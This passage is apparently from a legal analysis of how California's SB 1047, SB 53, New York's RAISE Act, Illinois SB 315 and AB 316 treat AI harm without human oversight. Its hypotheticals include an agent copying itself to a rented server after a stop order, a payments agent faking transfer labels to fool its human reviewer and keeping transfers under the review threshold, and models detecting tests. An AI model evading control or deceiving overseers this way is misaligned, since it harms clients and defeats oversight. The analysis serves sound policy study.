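thezvi also came closest to the subject of the clause. He argued that rules about particular uses would fail against future models that become autonomous, since such models could do harm "with or without humans intending for that to happen". This is persuasive for a model that nobody controls, because there is no user to obey the rules. It is weaker for a company that runs its own sales agent, since the state could require the company to check what the agent promises. He went through Newsom's message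 paragraph by paragraph but did not remark on its silence about the clause.

The scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told KQED that existing law had gaps, including on what to do about machines "when they go out of control in some way". He did not mention the limited-oversight clause, which would have filled part of that gap. He thought the Legislature had weakened the bill so much that its value was mainly symbolic.

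## What later laws kept and changed

SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed a year after the veto, contains a narrower version of the limited-oversight clause. The law has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have copied its wording into laws that take effect in January 2027. A separate California law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil lawsuits from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

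SB 53's counterpart to critical harm is "catastrophic risk". The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property or loss of it exceeds $1 billion. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

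- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no cost test and no catch-all for other grave harms.

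### From the veto to the new law

Fei-Fei Li led the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom asked the group for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, which he had said SB 1047 lacked.

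The group's June 2025 report found growing evidence for concerns about loss of control and pointed to signs that some models deceive strategically and can often detect when someone is testing them. Tests may therefore miss harmful unsupervised conduct, because a model that behaves well only under observation would look safe. But a sales agent can cheat customers while unsupervised without evading anyone's control, so the report supports SB 53's item on evading control more directly than its item on crimes. The group took no position on particular bills, so it did not supply the wording of either item.

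The wording changed over the summer of 2025. In July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft covered conduct "with limited human intervention" that would be extortion, theft or "a serious or violent felony" if a human did it. It kept "limited" from SB 1047's final text and restored the felony limit that had lasted thirteen days in June 2024. The earlier felony limit had left out nearly all large frauds, a problem the new draft avoided by adding theft and extortion.

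By 5 September, the bill referred to "no meaningful" rather than "limited" human oversight, and murder and assault had replaced the serious or violent felonies. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed the narrowing of the bill to opponents' concerns. It mentioned "narrowing and refining various definitions" but did not specifically explain the new oversight wording. One change broadened the bill, since the July draft had required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

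The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 57–7 and the Senate by 29–8, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Sixteen Assembly members had voted against SB 1047.

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) explains little about the clause. In its opening, Newsom gave as his reasons state oversight of advanced AI and a stronger ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents. Those reasons fit the law's reporting system, but they apply to the clause only indirectly, because harm by an unsupervised model is one of the incidents developers must report.

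Two of Newsom's three objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. It still covers only models above a computing threshold, and it makes no distinction for high-risk settings. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Newsom's office pointed to one answer, a yearly review in which the state's technology department recommends updates to the law (Office of the Governor of California). More likely, he accepted the clause because it now burdened companies much less. It still affects what they have to write about and report, but no longer determines whether they may release a model.

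### "No meaningful" instead of "limited"

SB 53 does not define "meaningful", just as SB 1047 did not define "limited". Still, the new clause stops applying at a much lower level of human involvement. If an employee reads one in every fifty of an agent's messages, most people would call the oversight limited, but the company could reasonably argue that it is still meaningful.

The new phrase also changed how many of the three safeguards must be lacking. "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision probably required a serious shortage of only one, whereas "no meaningful" oversight, intervention or supervision most naturally means that all three are absent. For example, an operator might watch a trading agent but be unable to halt it for ten minutes. Under SB 53, her watching may count as meaningful oversight, in which case the agent's crimes would fall outside this item even though she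 could not stop them.

That result is hard to defend as policy. A court might avoid it by deciding that oversight is meaningful only if the person can act on what she sees.

### A short list of crimes

SB 53 replaces SB 1047's general class of Penal Code crimes with four named crimes and adds cyberattacks. A developer can design tests for this list more easily than for a whole code of criminal law, and has less need to work out what mental state a hypothetical human would have had. Mental state still matters for some of the listed crimes, including theft and murder.

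The list leaves out arson, manslaughter and kidnapping. It also leaves out soliciting a crime, so a model that talks people into violence might not be covered unless a court treated it as taking part in any resulting murder or assault.

SB 53 still covers large frauds, because its list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises the matching Illinois provision as covering "fraud", which is slightly wider than the text. Moving a share price with fake orders, for example, is fraud in the everyday sense but not clearly theft. SB 53 also doesn't count a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, towards its damage threshold, so falling share prices alone would not bring an event like the Flash Crash over that threshold.

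SB 53 covers cyberattacks even if they don't hit critical infrastructure and wouldn't be crimes if a human had committed them, but only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047's cyberattack item had no such condition, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered any model that could "conduct or assist in" an attack. Under the final law, if a hacker approves every step while a frontier model shuts down a power grid, the attack falls outside the definition. This is a large gap because people were in charge of the best-documented AI attacks so far.

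Two other changes affect which crimes count. The model that acts must now be a frontier model. The 2024 clause could also cover a small model that a covered model had helped to build. The harm must also come from "a single incident". The July draft had added "scheme, or course of conduct", and deleting those words makes it harder to count thousands of small thefts together.

The table applies the 2024 clause and SB 53's whole definition to invented events. In each event, a model acts unsupervised but does not evade anyone's control. In every row except the last, the model is a frontier model that also meets SB 1047's cost test.

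| Event | 2024 clause | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots deliberately stab 60 people to death | Yes | Yes, as murder |
| An agent kills 60 patients through what would be gross negligence in a human | Yes | Probably not |
| Robots burn down empty warehouses worth $1.2 billion | Yes | No, arson is not listed |
| A sales agent defrauds homeowners of $620 million | Probably | No, below $1 billion |
| A sales agent defrauds homeowners of $1.2 billion over eight months | Probably | Doubtful, may not be a single incident |
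| A model breaks into a retailer's systems and destroys $1.2 billion of data | Yes | Yes, as a cyberattack |
| A small model that a frontier model built steals $1.2 billion | Probably | Probably not |

### Evading control as a separate item

SB 1047 addressed models acting outside their instructions only in its incident-reporting rules. SB 53 makes a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control a separate kind of catastrophic risk, and the Legislature names "loss of control" among the dangers in its findings. Such evasion counts whether or not it involves a crime or a lack of human oversight.

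SB 53 covers some accidents that SB 1047's clause excluded. Suppose a company orders an agent to stop, but the agent copies itself to a rented server and keeps working. Its mistakes then disable an ambulance dispatch system, and 60 people die. A human who made the same mistakes might not be guilty of any serious crime, so SB 1047's clause might not have covered the deaths. They would still count under SB 53 because they came from an incident in which the model evaded control.

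SB 53 does not define "evading" either. The word suggests that the model does something to avoid control, so a model that keeps running because its stop button is broken probably doesn't qualify. A model that hides its activity from its supervisors is harder to classify, because they have lost control in practice but could switch it off at any moment if they knew what it was doing.

Making loss of control a separate item clearly improved the drafting. The 2024 clause had to cover both fraud by an ordinary business agent that nobody was watching and a model that had escaped human control. These events call for different tests and safeguards.

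### When a person approves a tenth of the actions

Suppose a payments company gives an agent a profit target that it cannot reach honestly. The agent is built on a model that meets the thresholds of both laws, and an employee must approve a tenth of all transfers before they go through. Over one weekend, the agent makes 4,000 transfers. In 400 of them, worth $3 million each, it moves clients' money into the company's own trading account and labels the transfers as withdrawals. It then loses the whole $1.2 billion.

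A human who did this would be guilty of theft, and the loss exceeds both thresholds. The answer depends on which tenth the employee sees. The table uses the middle reading of "limited", which depends on whether people could realistically have caught the harm.

| What the employee checks | SB 1047: limited? | SB 53: no meaningful oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth, with labels that are obviously false on a careful look | No | No |
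| A random tenth, with labels too convincing for anyone to see through | Yes | Arguable |
| Only transfers above $5 million, so none of the thefts | Yes | Arguable |
| A random tenth, which she approves without reading | Yes | Probably |

Random checks are effective against repeated misconduct, even at a rate of one in ten. If each theft has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the employee, the chance that she has seen none of the first 44 is 0.9^44, or just under 1%. By then the agent has taken $132 million, about a ninth of the eventual loss. An attentive employee who could recognise the thefts would almost certainly have stopped most of them, so it is fair to call that oversight meaningful even if this employee was careless on the day.

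The $5 million rule is the hardest case because SB 53 refers to "conduct" without meaningful oversight, and that conduct could be either the 400 thefts, which nobody oversaw, or all of the agent's work over the weekend, when a person carefully checked the largest transfers. The first reading makes more sense, because checking honest transfers does nothing to prevent dishonest ones. But the company has a real argument for the second, and it would barely have had one under SB 1047's word "limited".

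SB 53's item on evading control may settle some of these cases. The agent arguably evaded its user's control if it chose transfers of $3 million because larger ones went to the employee, or if it wrote the false labels to deceive her. In either case, the loss could count without anyone deciding how much oversight is meaningful.

### Reports instead of a bar on release

SB 53 requires much less of developers once they have identified such a risk. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside evaluators and decide whether to release a model. In July, the Assembly privacy committee explained that the bill did not set specific standards for these frameworks.

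Suppose tests show that a new agent often steals when test conditions suggest that nobody is watching. SB 1047 could have barred its release. Under SB 53, the company may release it if the company's own framework allows. The company must publish a summary of its assessment and must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but SB 53 does not let the state stop the launch simply because the risk is unreasonable.

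A company can still bind itself by promising in its framework not to release a model that fails a particular test, because breaking that promise violates the law. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although customers, investors and journalists can read the frameworks and compare them. The Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly committee's September analysis. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to need a framework.

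Two other duties from SB 1047 disappeared. The July amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to have that ability. The final list of topics for a framework omits shutdown. Legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

SB 53 also covers models used inside the company that made them. A framework must cover the risk that such a model gets around "oversight mechanisms", and large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This reporting duty applies before any customer has seen the model. It matters because agents that write software or run experiments overnight are often the least supervised ones a company has.

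The incident reporting rules leave a gap for financial crime. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and stole $300 million without hurting anyone, the July draft would have required a report, because it counted loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". The final law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the theft is too small to qualify as a catastrophic risk that materialized. The developer would have to report it only if the model had also used deception to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

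### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out much closer to SB 1047. An early State Senate version covered a model that "acts with limited human intervention" and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The version the Legislature passed in June 2025, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), kept that broad class of crimes but changed the oversight test to "no meaningful human intervention". California's draft still had "limited" in July, so its drafters may have borrowed "no meaningful" from New York, though they could have arrived at it separately.

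The June 2025 text also prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". No later bill that passed came closer to SB 1047's bar on release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed the prohibition and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. The new definition replaced a whole class of offences with cyberattacks and a list of four crimes, and made evading control a separate item. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) understates this change when it describes the new definition as relying on the same general categories of conduct as the old one.

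Illinois used the same wording in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)). Legislators had a broader option in another Illinois bill, which counted any criminal offence requiring intent, recklessness or negligence, whether or not the negligence was gross.

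| Text | Human involvement | Conduct that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | "Limited" oversight, intervention, or supervision | Penal Code crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | "No meaningful" intervention | The same class, under New York's penal law | Replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | "Limited" intervention | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Amended before passage |
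| SB 53, as signed | "No meaningful" oversight, intervention, or supervision | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, final text | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Copying the list creates a small problem, because the states define these crimes differently. In California, a person can commit assault by trying to hit someone and missing. New York generally requires an actual injury. In Illinois, assault means making someone fear a blow, and the blow itself is battery, which the list does not mention. Courts will probably read "assault" in its ordinary sense, since it would be absurd to make an Illinois developer plan for robots that threaten to hit people but not for the hitting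 itself.

The laws differ more in their duties than in their definitions. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have done, while California gives them 15 days. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each topic, and it lets a new state office write further rules. Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance, because from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed the framework and transparency rules. The auditor does not have to test how a model behaves without supervision.

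### AB 316 and the claim that the AI did it

SB 53 and the laws modeled on it deal with disasters, and only the state can seek penalties under them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to harm of any size, including in lawsuits by ordinary victims. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, a Democrat from Sacramento, wrote the bill, which adds section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. Newsom approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

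The law bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It therefore covers businesses that deploy AI, which SB 1047 left to existing law. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell was concerned with smaller-scale harms than those SB 1047 targeted. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

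The defence was not strong to begin with. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with it. Its one example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount for travel to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

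CalChamber and TechNet, a technology trade group, accepted the aim of AB 316 but worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Such evidence can show what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far other people or companies were at fault. The committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence. The Legislature then wrote that assurance into the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025), which preserves other defences, including evidence on all three points.

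If a boiler shop's AI agent invents ten-year guarantees and customers sue for negligence, the shop cannot defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. The customers must still prove their case, and the shop can still argue that no reasonable shopkeeper would have expected an agent to lie about guarantees, or that the developer was more to blame.

The law leaves the hardest problem unsolved. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and users cannot foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. A defendant can no longer defend itself simply by saying that the AI acted autonomously, but it can still say that the AI acted unpredictably. AB 316 matters most if a defendant claims, as Air Canada did, that the AI is a separate actor whose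 choices break the link between the company and the harm.

By contrast, New York's RAISE Act states that it does not prevent a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a catastrophe. A developer might argue that its model's own behaviour is such a "factor". The provision does not create a defence, so a New York court could still reject that argument under ordinary law. In a California lawsuit, AB 316 would bar the argument if it amounted to claiming that the model caused the harm autonomously.
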